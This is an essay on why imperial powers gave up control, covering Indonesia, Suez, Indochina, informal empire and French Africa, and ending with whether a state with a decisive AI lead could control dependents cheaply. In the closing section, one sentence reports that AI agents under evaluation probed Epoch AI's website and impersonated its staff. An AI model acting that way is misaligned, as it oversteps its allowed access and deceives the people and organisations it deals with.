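The United States at first quietly supported the Dutch, whom it considered loyal allies in Europe. As Gouda and Brocades Zaalberg show in *American Foreign Policy and the End of Dutch Colonial Rule*, the Dutch East Indies were the only European colony included in the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Western Europe. In October 1947 the Dutch received a $26 million American credit for their army in Europe and diverted it to buy arms for use in Indonesia, and Washington did not object publicly.

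By then the Dutch had attacked the Republic once, in July 1947. They hoped to weaken it, capture productive land and show the Americans that Indonesia was stable enough to deserve a loan. The UN Security Council responded by setting up a committee to mediate. In January 1948 the committee's American member pressed the Republic to sign a truce, the Renville Agreement, on terms that strongly favoured the Dutch.

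American diplomats in Java soon began to doubt that the Dutch could win. In May, a telegram to the State Department (1948) predicted that the Dutch army could take the Republic's capital, Yogyakarta, and all the main roads within ten days, but that the result would be another Indochina, with far fewer exports. The diplomats thought the existing Republican government was probably the best they could expect, since any change would be to the left.

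That same month Moscow announced that it would exchange consuls with the Republic. Hatta, now prime minister, wanted American support, so he recalled the envoy who had negotiated the deal. In September local communists seized the city of Madiun, and troops loyal to Hatta and Sukarno crushed the revolt within weeks. *American Visions of the Netherlands East Indies/Indonesia*, also by Gouda and Brocades Zaalberg, reports that Merle Cochran, the new American member of the UN committee, met Hatta two days after the revolt began and told him that the revolt was an opportunity to show his determination against communism.

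The Dutch had spent years telling Washington that the Republic was a communist front. After the Republic defeated the communists at Madiun, this argument hurt the Dutch, because the more the Americans feared communism in Asia, the more they valued a nationalist government that had fought it. The Americans also worried that another Dutch attack would destroy that government and leave the communists to lead the resistance.

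On 7 December 1948 the State Department warned the Dutch in a note that an attack would put Marshall aid at risk, both for Indonesia and for the Netherlands. The Dutch ambassador protested, and the next day the Americans replaced the note with one that left out the threat to the Netherlands' own aid. The Americans feared that the Dutch would denounce the Marshall Plan as a way of bullying small countries.

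On 17 December George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, proposed cutting off aid to the Indies and telling the Dutch that, without a settlement, the United States would be ready to recognise the Republic. He thought Indonesia was probably the most crucial issue at that moment in the struggle with Moscow. On 19 December the Dutch attacked again, took Yogyakarta and captured Sukarno and Hatta.

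On 22 December Washington suspended Marshall aid to the Indies, but it had already authorised $61 million of the $64 million set aside for the colony, and deliveries continued. A New Zealand newspaper headlined the news *America Takes Drastic Action in East Indies Dispute*, while Tom Critchley, the Australian member of the UN committee, cabled home that the measure was "little more than a gesture" (*Critchley to Department of External Affairs*, 1948). Aid to the Netherlands also continued. *The Acting Secretary of State to the Consulate General at Batavia* (Lovett, 1948) reports that less than two weeks earlier American officials had allotted the Netherlands $74 million for shipments in 1949, and had reserved the right to review only the part meant for Indonesia.

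The pressure grew in 1949. On 28 January the Security Council called for the release of the Republic's leaders and for a transfer of sovereignty by July 1950. American senators threatened to cut off all Marshall aid to the Netherlands. On 31 March the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, met the Dutch foreign minister, Dirk Stikker, who was in Washington to sign the NATO treaty. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1949), Acheson said that without a settlement in Indonesia there was no chance that Congress would pay for military supplies to the Netherlands. Stikker replied that his government might reconsider signing the treaty, but as the meeting ended he asked whether to give his speech after the signing in English or Dutch.

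The Dutch were also changing their minds about what they needed from Indonesia. Hans Hirschfeld, who ran the Marshall aid programme in the Netherlands, argued early in 1949 that the Dutch could protect their investments better through an agreement with an independent Indonesia than by ruling it. Guerrillas were inflicting heavy losses, and almost half of all Dutch casualties in the four-year conflict came in 1949. The Dutch let the Republican government return to Yogyakarta in July and transferred sovereignty on 27 December. Indonesia accepted much of the colonial debt and promised to respect Dutch property.

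Gouda and Brocades Zaalberg think the Dutch left Indonesia so quickly largely because they saw they could not escape American pressure. Van der Eng objects that neither the offer of Marshall aid in 1947 nor the threat to stop it in 1948 prevented a Dutch attack. He considers the aid a catalyst, one influence among several. His objection is convincing for 1948, when Washington threatened to withhold money it had already mostly committed, then withdrew the more serious part of the threat. But by March 1949 the Dutch stood to lose future aid that Congress had not yet approved, and their army was caught in the guerrilla war that American diplomats had predicted. American pressure probably sped up the transfer of sovereignty, but it is much less certain that the Dutch would have stayed for long without it.

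Rivalry between the superpowers ended Dutch control of western New Guinea, but the Papuans there came under Indonesian rule instead. The Dutch had kept the territory when Indonesia became independent. By 1962 Sukarno was buying large quantities of Soviet weapons and threatening to invade. President John F. Kennedy's government wanted to keep Indonesia from moving closer to Moscow, so it pressed the Dutch to give up the territory, which they did that year. Indonesia took over in May 1963. In 1969 it had about a thousand selected delegates, rather than the whole population, approve its rule.

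American financial pressure worked much faster on Britain in 1956. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in late October, three months after it nationalised the Suez Canal Company. President Dwight Eisenhower feared that the attack would push Arab governments towards Moscow. Investors were selling sterling, and Britain's reserves fell by $279 million in November. Washington refused to support the pound or back a British request for money from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) until Britain agreed to withdraw its troops. Britain agreed in early December, and within days the IMF made $1.3 billion available. The Dutch had been able to ignore a threat to aid that was mostly on its way, but Britain needed new money within weeks. France had arranged an IMF credit before the invasion and was readier than Britain to keep fighting.

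### When rivalry kept dependents under control

The fear of communism that turned Washington against the Dutch also led it to pay for France's war in Indochina. Until 1950 the United States refused to support that war directly, though it knew Marshall aid was helping France afford it. Washington wanted France to give real independence to a Vietnamese government under the former emperor Bao Dai.

The communists won the civil war in China, and their troops reached the Indochinese border. In January 1950 China and the Soviet Union recognised the communist Ho Chi Minh's government as that of Vietnam. The United States recognised Bao Dai's government in early February and announced military aid in May. The Pentagon Papers' *Aid for France in Indochina, 1950-54*, part of a secret Defense Department history, concludes that Washington faced a clear choice between opposing colonialism and opposing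 communism, and chose to oppose communism. The competing recognitions left Vietnam with two governments and prolonged the war.

The sums in Indochina were far larger than anything at stake in Indonesia. By the end of 1954 the United States had spent about $2.6 billion, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *United States Increases Its Commitment to Aiding the French Military*. France still paid about 70 percent of the war's total cost between 1945 and 1955 (UQAM's *Financial Cost of Indochina War, France*). But by the time of France's final defeat, American aid covered some 78 percent of its current war costs, according to US Foreign Policy Perspective, so France was relying mainly on American money when it had to decide whether to fight for another year.

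Washington also had less power over France than over the Netherlands, because it wanted the French to stay in Indochina. France could therefore ask for more money by hinting that it might give up. The Dutch could gain nothing by threatening to leave Indonesia, since Washington wanted them to go. In 1953 France asked for another $400 million, and a State Department paper warned that "disastrous French withdrawal" would almost certainly follow if the Americans missed this opportunity. The Pentagon Papers list repeated American failures to bargain effectively with the French among the reasons the aid achieved so little.

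France mattered more to the United States than the Netherlands did because it had a veto in the Security Council and a Communist Party strong enough to worry Washington. The leaders of the two independence movements also differed in that Hatta had fought communists, while Ho was one. Direct evidence of Soviet control seems to have counted for less. In 1948 the State Department's intelligence office found signs of a Moscow-directed conspiracy in virtually every country of Southeast Asia except Vietnam.

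American officials cared most about who would govern after the colonial power left. They favoured independence when they expected a friendly or at least neutral government, and they paid for colonial rule when they expected a communist victory.

An ally could also delay independence if it had something Washington needed. In March 1961 the Kennedy administration voted in the Security Council for a resolution calling for reforms in Angola. But the US lease on an important Portuguese air base in the Azores was due to expire at the end of 1962, and the administration soon softened its criticism of Portugal.

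Both superpowers used force to keep clients from changing sides. Besides invading Hungary and Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union sent troops into Afghanistan in 1979. They killed the country's communist leader, Hafizullah Amin, partly because Moscow suspected that he might turn to the United States as Egypt had done. The CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954, and in 1965 the United States sent more than 20,000 soldiers to the Dominican Republic because President Lyndon Johnson feared it would become another Cuba. Each superpower was thinking about what the other might gain and which client might leave next, as none of these countries was valuable enough in itself to explain such efforts.

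These opposite effects make rivalry a poor predictor of when empires end, unless one also knows who would benefit from a dependent's independence. Thomas and Thompson (2018) argue in *Rethinking Decolonization* that colonial struggles also shaped the rivalry, helping to turn the Cold War into a worldwide conflict. Politicians like Hatta had their own reasons for drawing a superpower in, and they learned which arguments would persuade one.

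### What clients could bargain for

During the Cold War, a client that its patron was unwilling to lose had considerable bargaining power. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) from 1965 to 1997, presented himself as a barrier to communism in central Africa. In 1982 Erwin Blumenthal, a German banker whom the IMF had sent to help run the country's central bank, reported that corruption left its creditors no prospect of being repaid. The IMF and Western governments kept lending. Most Zaireans gained nothing from Mobutu's bargaining power.

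Dependents' bargaining power weakened quickly when the Soviet Union stopped competing with the United States. The United States ended most direct aid to Mobutu's government in Zaire in the early 1990s. In November 1991 Western donors suspended new aid to Kenya, which they had long supported as an anti-communist ally, and asked for political reform. The next month President Daniel arap Moi agreed to legalise opposition parties.

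A 2004 statistical study by Thad Dunning fits these cases. Earlier research had found that foreign aid had a small positive effect on democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1975 and 1997. Dunning divided the period in two and found the effect only after 1986, as the Cold War was ending. He argues that donors could not credibly threaten to withdraw aid while they feared losing a client to Moscow. Other causes could also explain the timing, since protest movements spread across Africa in the same years and the collapse of communism discredited one-party rule. But if Dunning is right, donors gained power over African governments when the rivalry ended, and they used some of it to demand elections.

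Payments for military bases are similar evidence. In 1988 the United States agreed to give the Philippines $481 million a year in aid for the last two years of its lease on bases there. Its final offer in 1991 was $203 million a year, although the drop was partly because a volcanic eruption had made one of the two main bases unusable. The Philippine Senate rejected the offer, and American forces left in 1992. The Philippines had lost bargaining power over the price, but the United States also had less reason to insist on staying.

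A new lender can restore some of a client's bargaining power, even without offering arms or an alliance. In 2017 the economist Diego Hernandez found that the World Bank attached fewer conditions to its loans to African countries that were also receiving Chinese aid.

### When a rival's help worked

A rival power can help dependents only if it can deliver what it promises. In 1956 Radio Free Europe, which the CIA funded, encouraged Hungarians to resist Soviet control, but Eisenhower would not risk a nuclear war by sending troops. The broadcasts may have made things worse by leading some rebels to expect help.

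The dependent must also be able to switch. When Joseph Stalin broke with Yugoslavia's communist leader, Josip Broz Tito, in 1948, Tito had his own army and police, and no Soviet troops were in the country. He survived a Soviet trade blockade with American loans and food, and later American weapons. Hungary's leaders had Soviet divisions on their territory, so no Western offer could have given them the same choice.

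Even then, the dominant power may fight unless it prefers a friendly or neutral independent state to a possession it has to contest with its rival. An ally may have to make that judgment for it, as the United States did for the Netherlands. The Soviet Union made the judgment itself in Austria, which it and the three Western allies had occupied since 1945. In 1955 it agreed to withdraw its troops if the Western powers withdrew theirs and Austria became permanently neutral. It gave up control of eastern Austria but kept the whole country out of NATO.

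On 1 November 1956 Hungary announced that it would leave the Soviet alliance and become neutral. Moscow would have gained nothing in return, because the West had no troops in Hungary to withdraw, and it risked other client states following Hungary's example. Soviet tanks attacked Budapest three days later.

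## How much control did powers keep after formal independence?

Many imperial powers hoped to leave their colonies as Moscow had left Austria in 1955, keeping what they most wanted and giving up the rest. A state can get a harbour, a copper mine or a friendly vote at the United Nations without running the local courts and schools. If a new government will supply these things by agreement, the imperial power saves the cost of ruling. Its loss at independence therefore depends on how much influence it can keep, and for how long.

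### Informal control where it was enough

The classic statement of this idea is Gallagher and Robinson's *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953). Historians had measured British interest in empire by the territory Britain ruled, and many concluded that mid-Victorian governments were indifferent to empire. Gallagher and Robinson compared this to judging an iceberg by the part above the water. Even in 1913, less than half of Britain's foreign investment was inside the empire. In their view, British policy hardly changed during the nineteenth century and amounted to "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary".

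Latin America was Gallagher and Robinson's main example of informal control that worked. When Spain's colonies broke away, Britain recognised Buenos Aires, Mexico and Colombia by signing commercial treaties with them. British companies later built and ran Brazil's railways. Once these economies relied on exports, the people who lived off the trade defended it in local politics, so British governments seldom had to intervene in the more reliable countries. This anticipates Robinson's later argument that empires depended on local collaborators.

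Informal control could fail because the other state was too strong. The cotton-growing American South depended on trade with Britain, but the industrial states still won tariffs against British goods. It could also fail because the other state was too weak. Foreign loans ruined Egypt's finances in the 1870s, and a revolt followed. Britain invaded in 1882, intending to restore the Egyptian ruler and leave, but the invasion damaged his government so badly that Britain could no longer control Egypt through it. Elsewhere in Africa, rival powers were claiming territory where British merchants had traded freely, and Britain annexed land it would have preferred not to govern.

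A metropole that rules only where influence is not enough should be willing to stop ruling once a capable and friendly local government exists and no rival is likely to move in. Gallagher and Robinson thought this was already happening. India had returned to "an informal connexion" with Britain, and they expected West Africa to follow.

Britain had no veto over India's major decisions after independence. India refused to join Western alliances and condemned the attack on Egypt in 1956. According to Hack, Britain's main aim in decolonizing was to hand over to an elite that was firmly in charge and would tolerate the remaining British interests. Britain failed completely at this in Aden, which it left in November 1967 with the territory in conflict. A state with Soviet and Chinese backing eventually emerged there. Britain had also hoped that its economic and technological leadership would hold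 its former colonies together, but the Americans and Soviets had far more to offer them.

### From British to American influence

Louis and Robinson (1994) argue in *The Imperialism of Decolonization* that the British Empire survived after 1945 on American money and support, because Washington wanted British help against communism. The two governments then replaced colonial rule with looser influence over the new states, backed mostly by American power. In Jordan, for example, the United States took over as the main foreign funder in 1957, after Britain's subsidy ended.

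This helps explain why Britain found it easier to leave places where it still had trade and investments. These could survive under an American-backed government, and Britain no longer had to pay for the soldiers.

But the Americans also pursued their own interests. In British Guiana (now Guyana), Cheddi Jagan's left-wing party won the 1961 election. London was prepared to grant independence under Jagan, but President Kennedy feared another Cuba and pressed Britain to wait. The CIA helped finance a long strike against Jagan's government. Britain changed the voting system, Jagan lost power after the 1964 election, and the colony became independent in 1966. Because the United States delayed the release of a British colony, Louis and Robinson's system is better evidence of lasting American influence than of lasting British influence.

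### Rights left for later bargaining

Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt's *Contracting States* (2009) treats sovereignty as a bundle of rights that a metropole can transfer in parts. A new state might get the land under an airfield while the metropole keeps the right to use the airfield for fifteen years. Cooley's *Property Rights, Sovereignty, and Security in the Post-Soviet Space* describes many such arrangements after 1991, in which the former Soviet republics became the legal owners of military and industrial sites and leased them back to Russia.

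Cooley and Spruyt borrow the idea of an incomplete contract from economics. No treaty can provide for every future change in oil prices, military technology or governments, and trying to settle everything might delay independence for years, so the two sides agree on a few terms and leave the rest for later. Whoever owns the asset decides whatever the treaty doesn't cover. At independence the metropole usually gets favourable terms, because it still holds the territory. Afterwards the new state owns the land, and the metropole has to ask it to renew the agreement.

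Suppose a base is worth £15 million a year to the metropole, and hosting it costs the new state the equivalent of £3 million. Any rent between these figures leaves both sides better off. Before independence, though, the metropole can threaten to delay the transfer of power. If avoiding the delay is worth £4 million a year to the colony's leaders, they would accept the base even if they had to pay £1 million a year themselves. If the two sides always settle halfway between the lowest rent the host would accept and the highest the metropole would pay, the rent changes as follows:

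| Stage | Host's minimum | Metropole's maximum | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before independence | −£1 million | £15 million | £7 million |
| After independence | £3 million | £15 million | £9 million |
| After a rival offers £8 million for the same base | £8 million | £15 million | £11.5 million |

Malta followed this pattern closely. At independence in 1964 it let British forces stay for ten years, and Britain promised about £5 million a year in aid over the same period. Dom Mintoff became prime minister in 1971, rejected the agreement and demanded far more money. Britain began to pull out, but in March 1972 the two governments settled on £14 million a year. Prices had risen by about half since 1964, so the real payment had nearly doubled. Britain paid only £5.25 million of it, and its NATO allies paid the rest, mainly because they feared the Soviet Union would get the harbour. British forces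 left for good when the new agreement expired in 1979.

An imperial power that expects to lose later bargaining over an asset may exclude it from the transfer. Britain kept sovereignty over two base areas when Cyprus became independent in 1960, and it still has them. In 1965 it detached the Chagos Islands from Mauritius so that the United States could have a base there, and it later expelled the inhabitants. Critical Legal Thinking's *Military Bases, Sovereignty, and the Longue Durée of British Decolonisation* (2026) notes that Mauritius had little leverage because it was negotiating its own independence at the time.

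The new state's advantage also depends on the former ruler not taking the asset back. Russia leased its naval base at Sevastopol from Ukraine under a 1997 agreement. In 2010 Ukraine extended the lease to 2042 in return for cheaper gas, which fits the theory. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and cancelled the agreement. Legal ownership gave Ukraine bargaining power only as long as Russia was unwilling to use force.

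### France in Africa

France kept more influence over its former African colonies than Britain did, and it began by making an example of Guinea, which refused its terms. In September 1958 de Gaulle asked the colonies to vote on joining a new French Community, which would give them internal self-government while France kept defence, foreign policy and the currency. A territory that voted no would become independent at once, without French help. About 95 percent of voters in Guinea voted no, while all the other sub-Saharan colonies voted yes.

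France recalled most of its officials from Guinea within about two months. They took files and equipment and destroyed some of what they left. France also stopped its aid. After Guinea introduced its own currency in 1960, French intelligence smuggled in forged banknotes. Guinea turned to Ghana and the Soviet bloc for money.

This did not save the Community. By the end of 1960 nearly every member had asked for and received independence. But their leaders had seen how much a break with France could hurt them, and most signed agreements with Paris on defence, money, trade and technical help. France had not planned this long in advance. Jean-Yves Grenier's *L'économie de l'empire colonial français et son modèle* (2024) reports the economist Denis Cogneau's judgement that the Fourth Republic had been quite unable to conceive of a gradual, negotiated path to independence within a French version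 of the Commonwealth.

The defence agreements let France keep troops in several countries and, in some cases, protect their presidents. When soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba of Gabon in February 1964, French paratroopers put him back in office within two days. A 1961 agreement with Côte d'Ivoire, Niger and Dahomey (now Benin) also gave France priority in buying uranium, oil and other strategic materials. In Cameroon, French officers helped the government fight a rebellion that had begun under French rule. An article in MR Online, a left-wing magazine, argues that independence gave France more freedom there than it had in Algeria, because the war attracted little international attention.

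The currency zone was the most durable part of the system. Most of France's former colonies in West and Central Africa kept the CFA franc, which France had created in 1945. France fixed its value against the French franc, and later the euro, and guaranteed that holders could exchange it. In return, members had to deposit a large share of their foreign reserves with the French treasury, and French officials sat on the boards of the regional central banks. Members got low inflation, but they could not devalue on their own when their exports became uncompetitive. In January 1994 they halved the currency's value against the French franc under heavy pressure from France and the IMF.

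Cogneau's *An Empire on the cheap* (2023) calls France's informal empire after independence "quite cheap" but finds that the ties gradually shrank in aid, trade and investment, though not in migration. In 2010, France was home to 56 percent of the migrants from its former African colonies who lived in rich countries.

According to Cogneau, France supplied 58 percent of the foreign direct investment in Cameroon and the former French Equatorial Africa, and 27 percent in Togo and the former French West Africa. But all its former colonies together received only 2.3 percent of French investment abroad. Gabon could therefore depend heavily on France while mattering very little to the French economy. This imbalance gave France influence, but it also meant that few French voters or companies would suffer if France lost it.

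### The troops leave

French soldiers returned to Mali in 2013 at its government's request to stop a jihadist advance, and many Malians welcomed them. The campaign spread to neighbouring countries and dragged on, and the jihadists gained ground. Officers seized power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023. Mali's new rulers brought in Russian mercenaries. The last French troops left Mali in August 2022 and Burkina Faso in February 2023.

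Niger was the clearest test of strength. After the coup of July 2023, the new government cancelled its military agreements with France. France replied that only the overthrown president could cancel them, and refused to move its 1,500 soldiers. Crowds gathered outside the base, and the authorities cut off supplies to the French embassy. In September President Emmanuel Macron gave in, and the troops had left by the end of December. In June 2025 Niger also nationalised a uranium mine run by the French company Orano. France had reversed a coup in Gabon in 1964 with a few hundred men. To do the same in Niger, it would probably have had to fight the national army, with the public against it and jihadists nearby.

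French forces soon also left countries whose governments were on better terms with Paris. Chad ended its defence agreement in November 2024, and French forces left within about two months. France handed over its main base in Côte d'Ivoire in February 2025 and its last one in Senegal that July, both by agreement. Djibouti, which renewed its defence treaty in 2024, hosts France's last large base in Africa.

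### When does influence count as control?

Some historians think that calling all this "empire" makes the word meaningless. Attard (2022), in *Informal Empire*, traces the dispute to Gallagher and Robinson, who used the term for everything from vague influence to outright possession. Martin Lynn, who studied British trade with West Africa, asked how far informal imperialism really counts as imperialism. Andrew Thompson once called Britain's informal empire in Argentina essentially a myth. A. G. Hopkins concluded that historians need the idea but that its uses are limited.

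The objection matters for explaining why powers give up control. If any unequal trade or aid counts as control, almost no imperial power ever gave it up, which leaves little to explain. A narrower test is whether the weaker state could still make a decision that the stronger one opposes, and what consequences it would face.

No sacrifice Hungary could have made in 1956 would have let it leave the Soviet alliance, so it was under Soviet control. Guinea could refuse France's terms, but the consequences were severe. They were much milder for Algeria. In 1965 it renewed the French oil companies' concessions in the Sahara, including some with fifty-year terms, according to Twala's *Sovereignty to the Letter*. Six years later it took 51 percent of the French companies' holdings. The companies tried to keep other buyers away from the oil, then accepted compensation.

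When a former dependent breaks with a stronger state, the harm that state inflicts should be distinguished from the help it merely stops giving. France's forging of Guinea's banknotes was coercion. Its ending of aid to Guinea is harder to classify, because France clearly meant it as punishment but no state has to subsidise another for ever. By this standard, the CFA franc looks more like a bargain with serious drawbacks than a form of control, at least in recent decades. Madagascar and Mauritania left it in 1973, and France treated neither anything like as harshly as Guinea. Guinea-Bissau, a former Portuguese colony, chose to join in 1997. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger expelled the French army but were still using the currency at the end of 2025, probably because they feared inflation and capital flight more than French retaliation.

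When a foreign power decides who governs a country, the government's agreement is weak evidence that the country is free to refuse. M'ba wanted French troops in Gabon, but those troops were the reason he was still president. The test also works badly when a threat is so convincing that nobody defies it. French influence may have been strongest in countries where presidents never asked the troops to leave.

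### What the expectation of influence did

In a 2010 study of trade from 1948 to 2006, the economists Keith Head, Thierry Mayer and John Ries found that independence had little effect at first on trade between a colony and its metropole. After four decades, though, this trade had fallen by about 65 percent. Hostile separations caused large and immediate losses. A metropole that left on good terms could therefore expect to keep most of its trade with the colony for years, so it gained little from formal control and could accept independence much more easily.

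Ministers deciding whether to leave had to guess how long their influence would last, and they often overestimated it. Indonesia promised in 1949 to respect Dutch property. But in December 1957, during the dispute over western New Guinea, Indonesian workers and soldiers began taking over Dutch companies, and the government soon nationalised them. By then the Netherlands had no army in Indonesia to take them back.

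## Would control still be costly for a state far ahead in AI?

To take its companies back from Indonesia in 1957, the Netherlands would have had to restart a war it had already found too expensive. A state far ahead of all others in AI might avoid such a war by guarding a mine with machines, or by shutting off software that an unfriendly government relied on. If AI made control cheap, it would weaken one of the main pressures that led earlier powers to leave.

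### What the advantage would consist of

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an actor has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses this definition. A decisive AI advantage is a narrower idea, because the lead is in AI and only has to be decisive in the matters the state chooses to contest, which may be few even if it could beat everyone.

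No state has a decisive AI advantage today, so a state with one is a hypothetical case. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. This large lead doesn't let Washington dictate to a nuclear-armed China.

A state could be ahead in one respect and not in others. With a military lead, it could defeat other armed forces, for example by using autonomous weapons or cyberattacks. With an economic lead, it could outproduce other countries. If banks, hospitals and factories abroad relied on AI services it controlled, it could cut off their access. Segal points out that AI companies could do this to weaker states in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

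A military lead alone would do little to reduce the cost of control. Britain and France had one over nearly all their colonies, and in Malaya and Kenya the main expense was policing the population. Control over AI services is more like France's guarantee of the CFA franc, except that the leading state could withdraw the services in minutes. This power works best as a threat. A government that loses its AI models may give in, but cutting it off doesn't help the leading state collect taxes or find rebels, and the supplier loses a customer.

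The advantage may also belong to companies rather than the state, in which case a government has it only to the extent that it can direct the firms that own the models. Segal reports that private AI investment in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

### Which tasks machines could take over

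AI could probably reduce the cost of surveillance more than any other cost of control. AI systems could do much of the work that registration clerks and intelligence officers did in Malaya, using phone records, payments, cameras and intercepted messages in any language. Unlike human staff, they would not need guards in the village, and a nationalist party could not win them over with better careers. Rebels could avoid some of this surveillance by going back to cash and couriers, but they would then organise more slowly.

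Administration is harder to hand over completely to AI. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a November 2026 test of six leading models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. A state with a decisive advantage would have better models. But a chief who settled a land dispute supplied authority as well as paperwork, and a village may reject a foreign AI system's ruling even when it is right.

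The mechanised armies of the twentieth century were so poor at occupation because police work such as arresting people has to be done in person. Robots that could search a house or staff a checkpoint would remove much of that weakness, and the leading state would lose fewer of its own people.

How much consent the leading state would still need from a dependent country depends on what it wants there. Guards can keep people away from a mine, but they can't make an engineer find the fault in a complicated machine, because hardly anyone else can tell whether she is really trying. If AI could do the engineer's work too, the leading state would need very little from the country except its land and underground resources.

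AI systems might also be unreliable in ways that colonial police were not. According to Epoch AI, agents being evaluated by another organisation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff in October 2026. A flaw or a successful hack in a system that policed thirty countries could affect all of them at once, whereas the Kenyan and Malayan police were very unlikely to mutiny at the same time.

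The dependents would have AI too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the most advanced models by a year or less. Rebels could use such models to forge documents, translate intercepted orders or look for holes in the occupier's software. In Gartzke and Rohner's model, this raises ρ_S, the effectiveness of the dependent's defence. If the dependent's effort is held constant, the metropole's best level of effort stays the same but yields less, and the return may no longer cover the fixed cost of empire.

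AI could also give more people a reason to resist. In Grossman and Iyigun's model, population growth lowers wages until people turn from work to theft. If machines took over farm and office jobs in a dependent territory, the effect might be similar, unless better policing made theft pointless.

### When control improves as fast as production

AI would probably raise both productivity at home, α, and effectiveness at control, ρ. In Gartzke and Rohner's model, higher productivity draws labour away from empire, while more effective control draws it back. With the numbers used earlier, the best amount of labour to keep at home is

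L* = (0.625 × α/ρ)²

and the rest, F, goes into control. Only the ratio of α to ρ matters here. When α rose from 1 to 1.2, F fell from 0.39 to 0.12. If AI now raises ρ by the same proportion, from 0.8 to 0.96, the ratio returns to its old value and F returns to 0.39. The state gives up control completely only when α is at least 1.6 times ρ. In the model, then, AI moves a state towards release only if it improves production at home by a larger proportion than it improves control abroad.

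Nobody knows whether AI would improve control or production faster. Control may have more room to improve, because policing still takes a lot of people, while factories have used machines for two centuries. But AI could speed up the research that raises productivity, and those gains could build on one another for a long time.

F measures effort, which is different from how much the state controls. Suppose again that the dependent's defence is constant and just strong enough to keep everything if the metropole makes no effort. The share of the dependent's wealth that the metropole captures is then 0.4 × ρ × F, up to a maximum of 100 percent. With α at 1.2, the results are as follows:

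| Effectiveness of control, ρ | Labour put into control, F | Share captured |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.12 | 4% |
| 0.96 | 0.39 | 15% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 25 | 0.10 | 100% |

As control becomes more effective, the state at first puts more labour into it. Once ρ passes about 2.7, the state already takes everything, and each further improvement lets it do so with less labour. At a ρ of 25, it puts less labour into control than it did at 0.8. The sizes of these changes mean little, but the pattern suggests that an observer who counted only soldiers and officials would think the state was withdrawing.

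AI could also lower the fixed cost of empire. A colonial ministry had no use at home, so a government could save its entire cost by releasing the last colonies. A state that already ran data centres and surveillance systems for its own purposes could extend them abroad at little extra cost. Each release would then save less and would no longer make the next one more likely.

### Chips in place of people

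In the model, the state divides one unit of labour, L + F = 1. A state that could make AI workers would not have a fixed amount of labour.

Suppose AI doubles the workforce and nothing else changes, with α at 1.2 and ρ back at 0.8. The labour worth keeping at home stays at 0.88, because the country has no additional factories or land for the new workers to use. All the extra labour goes into control, and F rises from 0.12 to 1.12. This result depends on AI workers arriving before there is more productive work for them at home.

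If capital at home grows as fast as the workforce, the share of labour used for control can stay the same. If b, the exponent on capital, is 0.5, doubling both labour and capital doubles output, and the state keeps 12 percent of its labour in control however large it becomes. But 12 percent of a bigger workforce achieves more against a dependent that has not grown. If the state's economy becomes ten times as large, the share it captures rises from 4 to 39 percent, and at about 26 times it reaches 100 percent.

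AI workers still need chips and electricity, so computing power could limit control over dependents as the supply of people once did. A chip used to read intercepted messages in a dependent can't be used to design medicines at home at the same time, just as a young man in a garrison can't work in a factory. Chips are scarce now. Epoch AI estimates that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the best use of a chip at home is to develop better AI, the leading state might decide that controlling most of its dependents is a waste of computing power.

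The cost of control would depend on how advanced the AI has to be. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, while the cost of running the most advanced models rises by a factor of 3 to 18. Checking tax returns or matching faces takes a fairly fixed level of skill. If such work cost $1 billion a year now and prices kept falling at those rates, in three years it would cost $1 million to $8 million a year. Outwitting rebels whose own AI is improving could require the latest models, which might remain expensive. The leader could therefore control a quiet dependent at little cost but still find a well-equipped revolt expensive to suppress.

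### What the leader would still want

A state with the best AI would mostly want things that its AI could not yet supply, such as advanced chips, which no country makes entirely by itself. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and Forethought imagines the United States having to rediscover all of ASML's progress before it could produce more chips. South Korea is strong in the fast memory that AI chips use. Most of the world's factories and manual workers would also be outside the leading country. In one of Forethought's examples, American AI systems instruct workers in German factories how to build better robots using German machines. The leader might also want minerals, customers, and sites for data centres or military bases.

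The leading state could buy most of these. Control would therefore gain it only what it could not get through trade, and it would be trading from a strong position. Suppose it produces 60 of every 100 units of world output, and a complete break in trade cuts everyone's output by two-thirds. The leader's output falls from 60 to 20, and the combined output of the others falls from 40 to about 13. Everyone is much poorer, but the leader still produces 60 percent of what remains. A government that cared mainly about its relative position could credibly threaten such a break.

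If trade failed, the leader would be more tempted to seize a mine or an airfield than a company like ASML. A mine or an airfield works under a new owner, but such a company depends on thousands of specialists and suppliers who could leave, slow down or make mistakes on purpose. Countries with valuable skills would therefore be safer than countries with valuable land, as long as the leader's AI lacked those skills.

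Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who writes about AI policy, argued in June 2026 that most countries without their own frontier models could lose any meaningful sovereignty. If the leading AI state wanted their land, a base or a resource, they would have little to bargain with. They might end up either annexed or discarded. Leicht advises them to hold on to the industries that AI development needs, such as chip equipment, advanced manufacturing and testing. But the leading state would then have a reason to build the same industries at home, and each one it built would make it less dependent on other countries.

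Leicht also considers a more radical option, in which allied middle powers such as Canada, Japan and the European countries build a frontier model together, at an estimated cost of about $500 billion over four years. Having their own model would greatly weaken the leader's power to cut them off. Leicht doubts they will build one, partly because the United States could refuse them chips.

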